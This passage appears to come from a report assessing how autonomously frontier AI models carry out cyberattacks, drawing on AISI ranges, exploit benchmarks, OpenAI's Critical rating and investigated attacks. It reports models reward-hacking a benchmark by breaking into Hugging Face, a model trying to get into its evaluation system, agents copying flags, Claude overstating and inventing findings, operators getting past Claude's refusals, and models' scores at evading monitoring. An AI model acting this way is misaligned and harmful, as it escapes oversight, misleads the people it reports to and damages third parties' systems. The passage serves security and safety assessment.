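AISI reported that both Astra models had carried out "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A routine attack checks which known weaknesses apply, but according to Zorz, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems, and built tools or repaired broken ones. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis.

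Many earlier agents failed because they stuck to a wrong explanation that an experiment might have ruled out. The Astra models' experiments may therefore help explain why they succeeded so consistently, as well as why they found unusual routes.

The novelty may come partly from the range as well as from the models. The Last Ones had weak defences and a planted route, so a model had little reason to experiment there. *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of ranges, reported in June that leading systems had already found weaknesses its designers did not intend. On Zero Energy, the models went further and turned such discoveries into a complete attack in run after run.

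OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's safety framework. One criterion for that tier is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI says its results support the rating. This is useful outside confirmation, although several features of the test limit what "hardened" and "from start to finish" mean here.

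### Safeguards and public access

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies when it deploys the models. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter safeguards on high-risk help. Only approved security users can access a version that refuses less, and OpenAI still monitors its use.

The finding that the models have this ability still holds, because a safeguard restricts what a model will do for a user without removing the skill. But AISI did not run the range with the safeguards on, so the test provides no evidence about whether a member of the public could get the same attack out of the released model.

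What attackers without special access can do depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up, since anyone can remove those models' safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), citing a joint British and American assessment from July, concludes that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended networks is no longer limited to a few closed models. The Last Ones is a network of this kind, and it is much easier than Zero Energy.

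### No security team

Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran throughout, so the models succeeded despite some automated defences. But no person or AI system was there to investigate alerts, lock accounts or disconnect machines. The result doesn't show whether the models would have escaped detection, kept their access or caused real damage.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6, so an alert security team would have most of a day to notice the first and almost two days to notice the second. The fastest run would fit into a single night, when many companies have nobody watching. The models can find a way through defences that don't react, but it is unclear from this test whether they would finish before someone stopped them.

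The network also lacked some passive defences, because AISI switched off a group of Windows security features that worked poorly inside the simulation, including one that protects stored login secrets. Some routes would probably have been harder with them on. The machines had no software updates from September 2026 or later, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network may have contained flaws that a company with fully up-to-date software would have fixed.

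Zero Energy can still fairly be called "hardened" compared with The Last Ones, and many real companies are further behind on their updates. But the result doesn't prove that the models can defeat a network with every recommended protection in place.

### An accidental foothold

AISI intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first and then move inwards. The range's router was misconfigured, which let them skip that stage and reach protected internal services from their starting machine. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

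With this caveat, the result shows only that the models got from a position inside the network to control of the research systems. It does not show that they broke into a hardened company from outside, as many press accounts describe it, and getting in from outside is a large part of many real attacks.

The comparison with AISI's earlier ranges is more reliable. Models also began with network access on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so the mistake made the starting points more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, apparently with the same foothold, so the foothold alone did not make the range easy.

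The mistake also weakens the contrast between a planted route and an unplanted one. Nobody put the opening there on purpose, but it wasn't part of the secure design that the experts had reviewed. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and attackers look for them and use them, so the test is realistic in that respect. But it doesn't show how the models would have done against the network AISI meant to build. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one at an existing foothold.

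### One developer and one small network

All three models came from OpenAI, so the results don't show how other developers' best models compare. AISI expects to test some of them on Zero Energy. OpenAI may not be alone for long, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had models from April that could finish The Last Ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and its failure may exaggerate how suddenly OpenAI's models improved within a few months. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so part of the difference may come from comparing it with more expensive models. The improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to interpret, since both solved the same range and the newer one took little more than a third of the time.

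Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and, unusually, runs entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services. It has no staff at work and no forgotten old systems. A large, untidy network gives an attacker more openings, including people to deceive, but also far more to search through and more chances to get lost.

The models also had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve it.

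AISI did not measure how much a human guide would add, so Zero Energy alone is not enough to calculate the autonomy gap. GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded 12 out of 12 times, so guidance could hardly raise its success rate, though it might make the attack faster, cheaper or quieter. Guidance could make a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. If brief expert advice were enough for it to solve the range, an attacker with that expertise could have used the model in July to do what only a newer model could do alone.

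## How do models fare against hardened and defended targets?

The makers of phones, browsers and databases have spent years repairing flaws that attackers and researchers found, so their current products are a harder test than most simulated networks. By September 2026, models could break into some of these products without human help, but they failed the hardest challenges that Irregular set. There is much less evidence on defended targets, because few tests have included a human or AI defender who could respond to an attack.

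### Attacks on current products

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in a benchmark called FrontierCyber. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge specifies a real system, a goal and a starting position. A model might have to start in a physical phone's browser and reach the phone's contacts, or run code inside a service that processes images. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look, and the products keep their normal defences where the test set-up allows it. As in a CTF, the model proves it succeeded by recovering a flag.

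Irregular can't know beforehand how hard such a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. So it predicts difficulty from features such as the strength of the protections and how thoroughly researchers have already examined the code, then sorts the challenges into four bands.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
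| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The predictions only loosely match the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The Elite result is also based on only seven challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time. So the Elite challenges are probably harder for GPT-6 Astra than the others, but its true success rate on them could be well above zero.

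Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The zero-days it found came with conditions that show what this means in practice:

- One was in a widely deployed database, including the latest release. An attacker would need network access to the server.
- One was in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines such code, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get out of it.
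- One was in an up-to-date mobile device. It let an app tamper with text messages, but only if the app already had permission to read them.

The database flaw is the most worrying of these, since many companies have database servers that other machines on their network can reach.

Not all 86 successes involved a zero-day. FrontierCyber includes some older versions of products with known flaws, for which the model still has to work out an exploit. Some cases fall between a known flaw and a zero-day. In an earlier round, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed a fix that a program's developers had added to their source code 55 minutes before the test began. The model had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared, and the developers released the fixed version four days later. Until then, users could not have protected themselves by updating.

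GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in that earlier round and 15% in the later one. The higher score doesn't mean the model improved. Irregular warns against comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark, because the set of challenges changes as products do and a challenge gets easier once its flaw becomes public. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is sounder because Irregular used the same version for both models.

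### How much standard defences help

Some defences make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, for instance by placing a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model received a description and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to produce a working exploit. The researchers first ran the tests with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful attempts with them on.

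| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 71% of Mythos Preview's. This suggests that standard defences help less against stronger models, though the evidence is weak with so few models. The percentages may also slightly overstate the defences' effect, because models don't succeed every time and some of the repeated attempts would probably have failed with the defences off too.

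The model's safeguards made a larger difference than the targets' defences. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. But Wang and colleagues used ordinary prompts, so their result is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop someone determined to get past them.

Later models did better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because OpenAI used a slightly smaller version of the benchmark and removed the time limit.

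### A perfect score and a 39% score

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a related benchmark, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8 with the engine's standard defences on. It divides each exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model receives each flaw along with the developers' fix, so it has to develop an exploit but doesn't have to find the flaw.

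In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on a single flaw. When Lee and Brumley coached the models during the attempt, some did better and others did worse, but no public model reached the last step on a second flaw. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

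OpenAI itself doubts that this score reflects skill alone, because the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. On one task, GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ends. The announcement gives both sets of scores:

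| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| Internal version, 20 recent flaws | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |

Memorised answers are only one possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39%. The older version gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts reaches the last step, and partial credit for getting part of the way. The 39% on the new version can't be a simple count of successes out of 20, so it is presumably an average over several attempts, which is a stricter measure. The new version also includes official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. If five of them were, for example, the highest possible score would be 75%, and 39% would be about half of that.

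The improvement between models is also clearer on recent flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the older version of the benchmark and 3.4 times as high on the new one, even when GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer limits. The older version had become too easy for its scores to reflect the difference. During the new test, GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

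OpenAI ran these tests without production safeguards. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused to write even a demonstration exploit.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability. A model reaches a level if it meets either of that level's two conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human intervention, in many hardened critical systems |
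| Second condition | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal |
| Main danger | Many more attacks of existing kinds | A new kind of threat with no precedent |
| When safeguards must be in place | Before release | During development as well |

The levels differ in both the target and the novelty of the attack. A model that could run thousands of ordinary break-ins would be High but not necessarily Critical, because Critical is only for models that could produce attacks defenders are unprepared for.

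OpenAI's models moved quickly from one level to the next. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model might reach High. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and had paused any work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The 2025 framework had called for halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for this level. OpenAI said its safeguards were now good enough for release, and released the model two days later.

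The most direct evidence for the rating comes from two long tests on widely used software: a browser and the core of an operating system. The model received the source code, common research tools, web access and a goal, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

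GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run code on the machine. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, the model also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

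In the browser test, people did slightly more than set the goal, because they noticed that the first target was too weak and assigned a second one. An attacker would also have noticed this when the exploit failed against an ordinary browser. The hard part was getting past the protections that the first target lacked, and the experts did not tell the model how to do that. Both tests come very close to full autonomy as it is defined for attacks on networks.

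Two products are not "many", but OpenAI also counted broader results, including an internal test on 22 pieces of software similar to some it uses itself. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI then had to judge whether this range of successes was wide enough. Caution makes sense for this kind of threshold, because a company that waited for proof on dozens of critical systems would have the dangerous model for some time without the required safeguards.

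### Can a Critical model fail every Elite challenge?

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can break many hardened systems, while Irregular saw it break no fully hardened ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the threshold requires success against many well-protected systems, not the hardest ones. A model can meet it and still fail seven especially difficult challenges.

The browser result is harder to reconcile with Irregular's conclusion. An official browser release with its protections on seems like a fully hardened target, and Irregular's own browser finding worked only because the sandbox was off. Effort and web access may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's model could use the web and spent a total of 41 hours on the browser, whereas Irregular tested without access to the public internet. As with token budgets on easier tasks, a model that fails under one set of limits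 may succeed under looser ones.

The goals may also have differed. OpenAI's browser attack required someone to open a file, and the operating-system attack began with an account on the machine. Some FrontierCyber challenges require much more, such as taking over a phone through an incoming message, with no action from its owner, and keeping control after a restart. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about the word "hardened", which covers everything from an updated browser to a phone that has to withstand such an attack.

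For an organisation, OpenAI's browser test matters more than the Elite result, because attackers rarely need to defeat a company's best-protected device if its employees open files in browsers all day. The Elite result suggests that the strongest protections still keep models out, at least at the level of effort Irregular allowed.

The threshold's other condition concerns whole attacks, and the evidence for it comes mainly from AISI's later results on Zero Energy.

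### Avoiding detection

A hardened product resists attacks passively, while a defended one also has people or tools monitoring for signs of attack. Some of Irregular's Atomic Challenges require the model to complete a task without setting off existing security and monitoring tools. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

Evasion is the one area in which Irregular saw almost no improvement. GPT-6 Astra's average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A small gain in evasion could have gone unnoticed, though, because the three skills together have only 22 challenges and one model's score differed by five points between rounds. In the earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% in evasion and GPT-5.5 scored 54%.

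A success rate of about half would be a serious handicap in a long attack. An intruder with a 52% chance of evading each of three independent monitoring systems would evade all three only 14% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because different systems may miss the same things and the challenges don't correspond to steps in an intrusion. Still, the estimate is consistent with the NCSC's remark that current AI-driven attacks are easy to detect.

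One possible explanation is that little has pushed models to learn stealth, because most puzzles and ranges, including AISI's, reward reaching the goal even if the attack is easy to detect. If so, the scores could rise quickly once developers or attackers start training models to evade detection.

### Tests with something watching

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of models on a separate copy of the institute's research platform, with the same detection systems as the live version. The models began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

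One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system correctly identified some of the more aggressive behaviour as abnormal. Whether a company detects such activity could therefore depend on which system it has bought and how well it has set it up. Nobody tested whether an alert would have led to a response in time. AISI's security staff took part in the exercise, so they knew an attack was under way.

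The exercise also allows a rough comparison of autonomous and guided work on a real system. In one approach, an agent worked alone, while in another, a security researcher approved each action and followed the best leads by hand. Both approaches led to the same non-obvious mistake in how the platform separated its users, which took five linked steps to exploit. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens. People still had to build the set-up for the autonomous agent, but the researcher's guidance doesn't seem to have been necessary for the most important finding.

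*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the RAND report on Claude Code, called in June for tests in which defenders can detect and counter an attack. Sperisen and colleagues argued that tests of attack alone ignore how AI helps defenders, who can use the same models. They also explained that tests with defenders are rare because they cost much more to build and the result depends on how good the defenders are. A model that beats a tired junior analyst may lose to an experienced team, and neither result gives a score that another tester could reproduce.

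Using AI as the defender avoids some of these problems, because a tester can run the same defender many times. Mayoral-Vilches and co-authors ran contests in late 2025 where agents attacked and defended the same machines simultaneously. *ZERO-APT*, a system from June 2026, has one model attack, another search the activity logs for signs of the attack, and a judge decide the outcome of each round. In the few experiments of this kind, AI defenders have prevented every attack in some set-ups and lost machines in every attack in others. The results depend so much on the network that they don't yet support a general estimate of how often an autonomous attack would get past a defender. They also don't show how well human security teams would do.

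### What a test with defenders would have to measure

Time is the most useful thing to measure, because a defender only has to notice an attack soon enough to stop it before it reaches its goal. A test should record when the attack began, when the first correct alert appeared, when someone acted on it, and how far the attacker had got by then.

Suppose defenders have a 5% chance in each hour of noticing an attack and stopping it. An attack that takes 43 hours, about the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, would finish undisturbed 11% of the time. One that takes 15 hours, about the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would finish 46% of the time. The 5% is made up, and a faster attack may also be noisier. But the calculation shows that models can become much more dangerous to defended networks just by working faster, which makes flat evasion scores less reassuring.

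The test would also need a stated level of defence. *ZERO-APT* (2026) has three. At the lowest, the defending model has to find the attack among logs full of normal activity, with no ready-made detection rules. The middle level adds four such rules and removes the normal activity. At the highest, the defender is also told the attacker's usual methods. These levels make results easier to compare, but the two stronger ones are unrealistic in omitting the normal activity that real security teams always have to separate from attacks.

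A test of defences should count interrupted services and false alarms as well as intrusions. A team could stop every intrusion by disconnecting the whole company, so the contests that Mayoral-Vilches and co-authors ran required defenders to keep their services running. False alarms matter because people who get a hundred of them a day will learn to ignore real alarms.

Tests should also make failed attacks have consequences. Each attempt on AISI's ranges starts afresh, but in a defended network, the first failure may lead defenders to close the entry point and watch more closely, which makes the next attempt harder. A test could measure this effect by letting defenders remember earlier attacks.

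To measure the autonomy gap, testers would have to run the same model against the same defenders twice, once alone and once with an expert steering it. The expert might help little with the technical work but a good deal with deciding when to stop, wait or give up a risky line of attack. The difference could be larger than on an undefended range, where such decisions have no consequences. Testers could already build some of these decisions into existing benchmarks. Irregular says that future FrontierCyber challenges could keep the same real products as targets but require a model to reach its goal without setting off specified alerts.

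## How much did people still do in known real attacks?

Evidence about real attacks comes from investigators who reconstruct them afterwards, because researchers can't repeat an attack on a real organisation with and without an expert steering the model. In the malicious cases with enough published detail, people appear to have chosen the victims, and models did much of the work that followed. The fullest account of what people decided during an attack is of GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign.

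| Case | Who chose the target | Who decided at key points | Who checked the output | How the human share is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | People | People, at a few approvals | People | The developer's records of how the group used its model |
| Taiwanese government bodies, July 2026 | Probably people | Disputed | Not public | Files recovered from the attackers, and a government investigation |
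| Central Asian governments, reported November 2026 | Probably people | A person sending instructions, with some commands needing no approval | Not public | A server the attackers left exposed |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not known |
| Attacks described by the NCSC, autumn 2026 | Not public | Varied, with people taking over in some | Not public | Victims' reports, without a measured share |
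| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The models | The models | Nobody, as far as is known | The developer's own account |

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it says the Chinese state sponsors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

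People started each operation by entering a target, and they had to get past Claude's refusals before it would take part. Claude then searched for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen login details and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. On the scale of guidance used for tests, this is work with checkpoints, because people decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen login details to go further into the network, and which data to take and keep.

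Operators spent little time at the checkpoints. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people did a larger share of the whole effort, 10% to 20%, presumably because that figure also covers work such as starting the campaigns.

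Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported finding login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator can easily catch a false password by trying it, but needs more knowledge to recognise that a supposedly secret document is already public.

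The approvals are weaker evidence that the model needed people. A spy agency has reasons to control when an operation escalates, such as avoiding detection or a diplomatic row, and might make even a hacker it trusted completely ask for approval. Anthropic's account establishes that people approved these steps, but nobody knows how far Claude would have got without having to wait for them.

People also seem to have taken over at the end. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after it had collected the intelligence it wanted from the first intrusions.

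### What lies behind the 80% to 90%

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work on its own. It bases this on the number and pace of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign produced thousands of requests, at sustained rates of several operations per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

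The pace of the requests is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but it doesn't show who was making the decisions. An ordinary scanning program can send requests just as quickly without deciding anything. Measuring shares of the work by activity also gives little weight to a ten-minute decision about whose data to steal, compared with thousands of automated requests, although the whole operation may depend on that decision.

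Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. If the operators studied a victim by hand, used another company's model or spent a week building their software, that work would not show up in Claude's records. The operators may therefore have done more than 10% to 20% of the total work.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers used, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Some victims could therefore check its account against what they saw on their own networks, but outsiders could not.

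This makes the 80% to 90% figure hard to verify, but the criticism weakens the rest of the account less. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a case of spies misusing its own product. It had more reason to describe the model as highly capable, and it used the case to argue that defenders need AI too. The list of human approvals is probably the most reliable part, because it makes the campaign look less autonomous than the 80% to 90% figure does.

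### Four days in Taiwan

The intrusions into Taiwanese government bodies that became public in August 2026 may have come closer to full autonomy. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that over four days in July, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. The attack also extended to the nuclear safety agency, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

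Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, says that up to eight agents worked under an automated system that decided what to do next without human intervention. According to a Dream executive, when a defence blocked one approach, the system researched other techniques and adapted. If this is accurate, it would be a notable improvement, because Irregular had found in late 2025 that models were bad at recovering from dead ends.

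Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described the attack differently, saying the hackers had taken a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional operations with AI agents. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) likewise attributes the attack to overseas hackers who used agents.

Both descriptions could be right, because Dream and the ministry had different evidence. Dream's researchers recovered an archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' system had generated, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The files record some of the system's planning, including how it assigned agents to different targets and techniques, so they are more direct evidence than the pace of requests. But the archive would not include anything people did by hand on another computer, while an investigation of the victims' systems might find traces of it.

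The attack came in 12 waves, about three a day. If the system started each wave itself, people may have done very little after the beginning. If someone read the results of one wave before launching the next, there were up to 11 human checkpoints, and the ministry's word "hybrid" would fit well. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the system launched the waves, but a person could still have read the results in between.

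Other reports also point to a small human role. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты взломали 85 правительственных аккаунтов Тайваня за четыре дня*, reports that a single phrase was enough to start the AI working on the government's sites. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes the attack as fully autonomous. Both reports appear to draw on Dream's findings, so they add little independent support.

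Dream's analysis of the language in the files pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where the attack came from. Because the operators haven't been identified, investigators can't say how skilled they were or how much they prepared. A skilled team could have done most of its work before the four days began.

The timing suggests that the defenders reacted too late to interrupt the agents. *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (謝, 2026) reports that Taiwan's security monitors noticed the attack in July and began issuing warnings on 20 July. SecureWorld dates the four days to early July. If that is right, the warnings began only after the agents had finished, though individual agencies may have responded sooner.

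### Servers that attackers left exposed

Investigators learned about several other campaigns because the attackers had failed to secure their servers. The security firm CloudSEK found a server belonging to Silent Lynx, a group that was spying on Central Asian governments and has suspected links to Kazakhstan. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that an AI agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces of the intrusions. The operator could send it instructions from a phone.

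This operator still directed the work, but the attackers had set up the agent to run certain potentially destructive commands without asking for approval. A professional tester would normally want to approve such commands, but an attacker has no client to protect, so these approvals may be among the first that criminals drop.

Trend Micro found a similar server in a campaign against governments and companies in Latin America. The exposed data included the attacker's conversations with the agent. Such conversations are probably the best evidence of human work in a real attack, because they show what the person asked for and when. With a full set, an investigator could count and classify the person's interventions, as Yu and colleagues did in their experiment with penetration testers.

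A person who gives only occasional instructions can also run many attacks. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who carried out dozens of operations in just over two weeks. Nobody could have carried out that many by hand in much depth, although the operations may have varied greatly in size. Human work per victim can therefore fall even if the attacker works as many hours as before.

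These cases may not be typical. Operators careless enough to leave a server open to the internet may also supervise their agents less. More disciplined groups could be controlling their agents much more closely, or giving them more autonomy, without leaving records that outsiders can find. The companies that publish these investigations also sell security services, so they are most likely to report the most alarming cases in detail.

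### The European Commission

Confirmation that an attack used AI can reveal little about how much people did, as the attack on the European Commission shows. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. According to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), the attackers used a publicly available AI tool. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say who they were, how large the attack was or whether it had ended.

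Cameron (2026) reports in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* that Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign". The phrase could mean that an agent chose and carried out every step, or that people used a model for parts of the work. The Commission has not published anything that shows which is true. The tool was publicly available, so the attackers didn't need to develop their own, but they may still have needed skill to use it.

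The disruption reportedly affected the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. Some of it came from the response and not directly from the attackers, because the Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand.

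None of this is evidence of a high degree of autonomy, because an attack can cause serious disruption even when a person directs every step.

### The rise since September

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the NCSC in November 2026, covers many attacks the agency had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents in which attackers used AI agents. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but none of the weaknesses involved was new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked.

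The rise seems to have been recent. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Part of the later increase may have occurred because victims are more likely to report an attack as AI-driven once they know what to look for.

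People remained involved in at least some of these attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people. In such a case, the agent may try to break into many organisations' outward-facing systems, and a person may then decide which successful break-ins to pursue. The NCSC's account doesn't establish how common this division of labour is.

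The agency found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect. This fits the tests in which GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on its predecessor at evasion. It also suggests that the operators didn't restrain their agents much, since an experienced intruder who approved each step would probably have slowed them down. But some attackers don't care about detection, especially if they target thousands of victims and need only a few successes.

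The attacks the NCSC hears about may also be unrepresentative. Organisations report the attacks they notice, and noisy ones are the easiest to notice and to recognise as the work of an agent. If a skilled group used a model quietly, its victims might miss the attack or take it for ordinary human hacking. The NCSC's description is reliable for the attacks it has seen, but attacks involving AI may on average be quieter and more carefully supervised than those.

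### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online, although nobody had asked them to. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 21 July report that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried out the intrusion while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

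People had chosen the benchmark and started the run. The models then chose Hugging Face as a way to get a better result. In GTG-1002, by contrast, people picked the victims and the model worked out how to get in.

This incident demonstrates more technical ability than any of the malicious cases. The attacks the NCSC described used old weaknesses, while the models in this incident found new ones and combined them into a working intrusion. Epoch AI did not find this surprising, given how well models with their safeguards disabled had done in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, but it was working alone, whereas a stronger model had helped it in the Hugging Face intrusion. The two targets may also have differed greatly in difficulty.

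The incident is weaker evidence that a criminal could rely on a model to break into a particular victim. The models needed only some route to a better score, and they may have tried others first. An attacker who wants one company's data can't switch to an easier target. A single publicised success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

The most advanced of these intrusions had no criminal behind it, partly because criminals had less access to the strongest models. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the use of their strongest models for hacking, and Epoch AI judged that open-weight models had not yet reached the same level. OpenAI's own staff could run an unreleased model in a way outsiders could not. The malicious cases therefore mostly show what attackers did with the models they could get, not what the best models of the time could have done.

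Models have taken similar shortcuts in tests. Milner and colleagues found that agents copied flags from published solutions when the intended attack was difficult or impossible. Epoch AI also describes a case from AISI in which a model was mistakenly given an impossible challenge and tried to get into the system running the evaluation, which set off a security alert. At Hugging Face, the same kind of shortcut led into another company's systems.

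### Unintended actions on real websites

In similar incidents over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, as Martin reported in September. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so the Hugging Face intrusion was unusually sophisticated.

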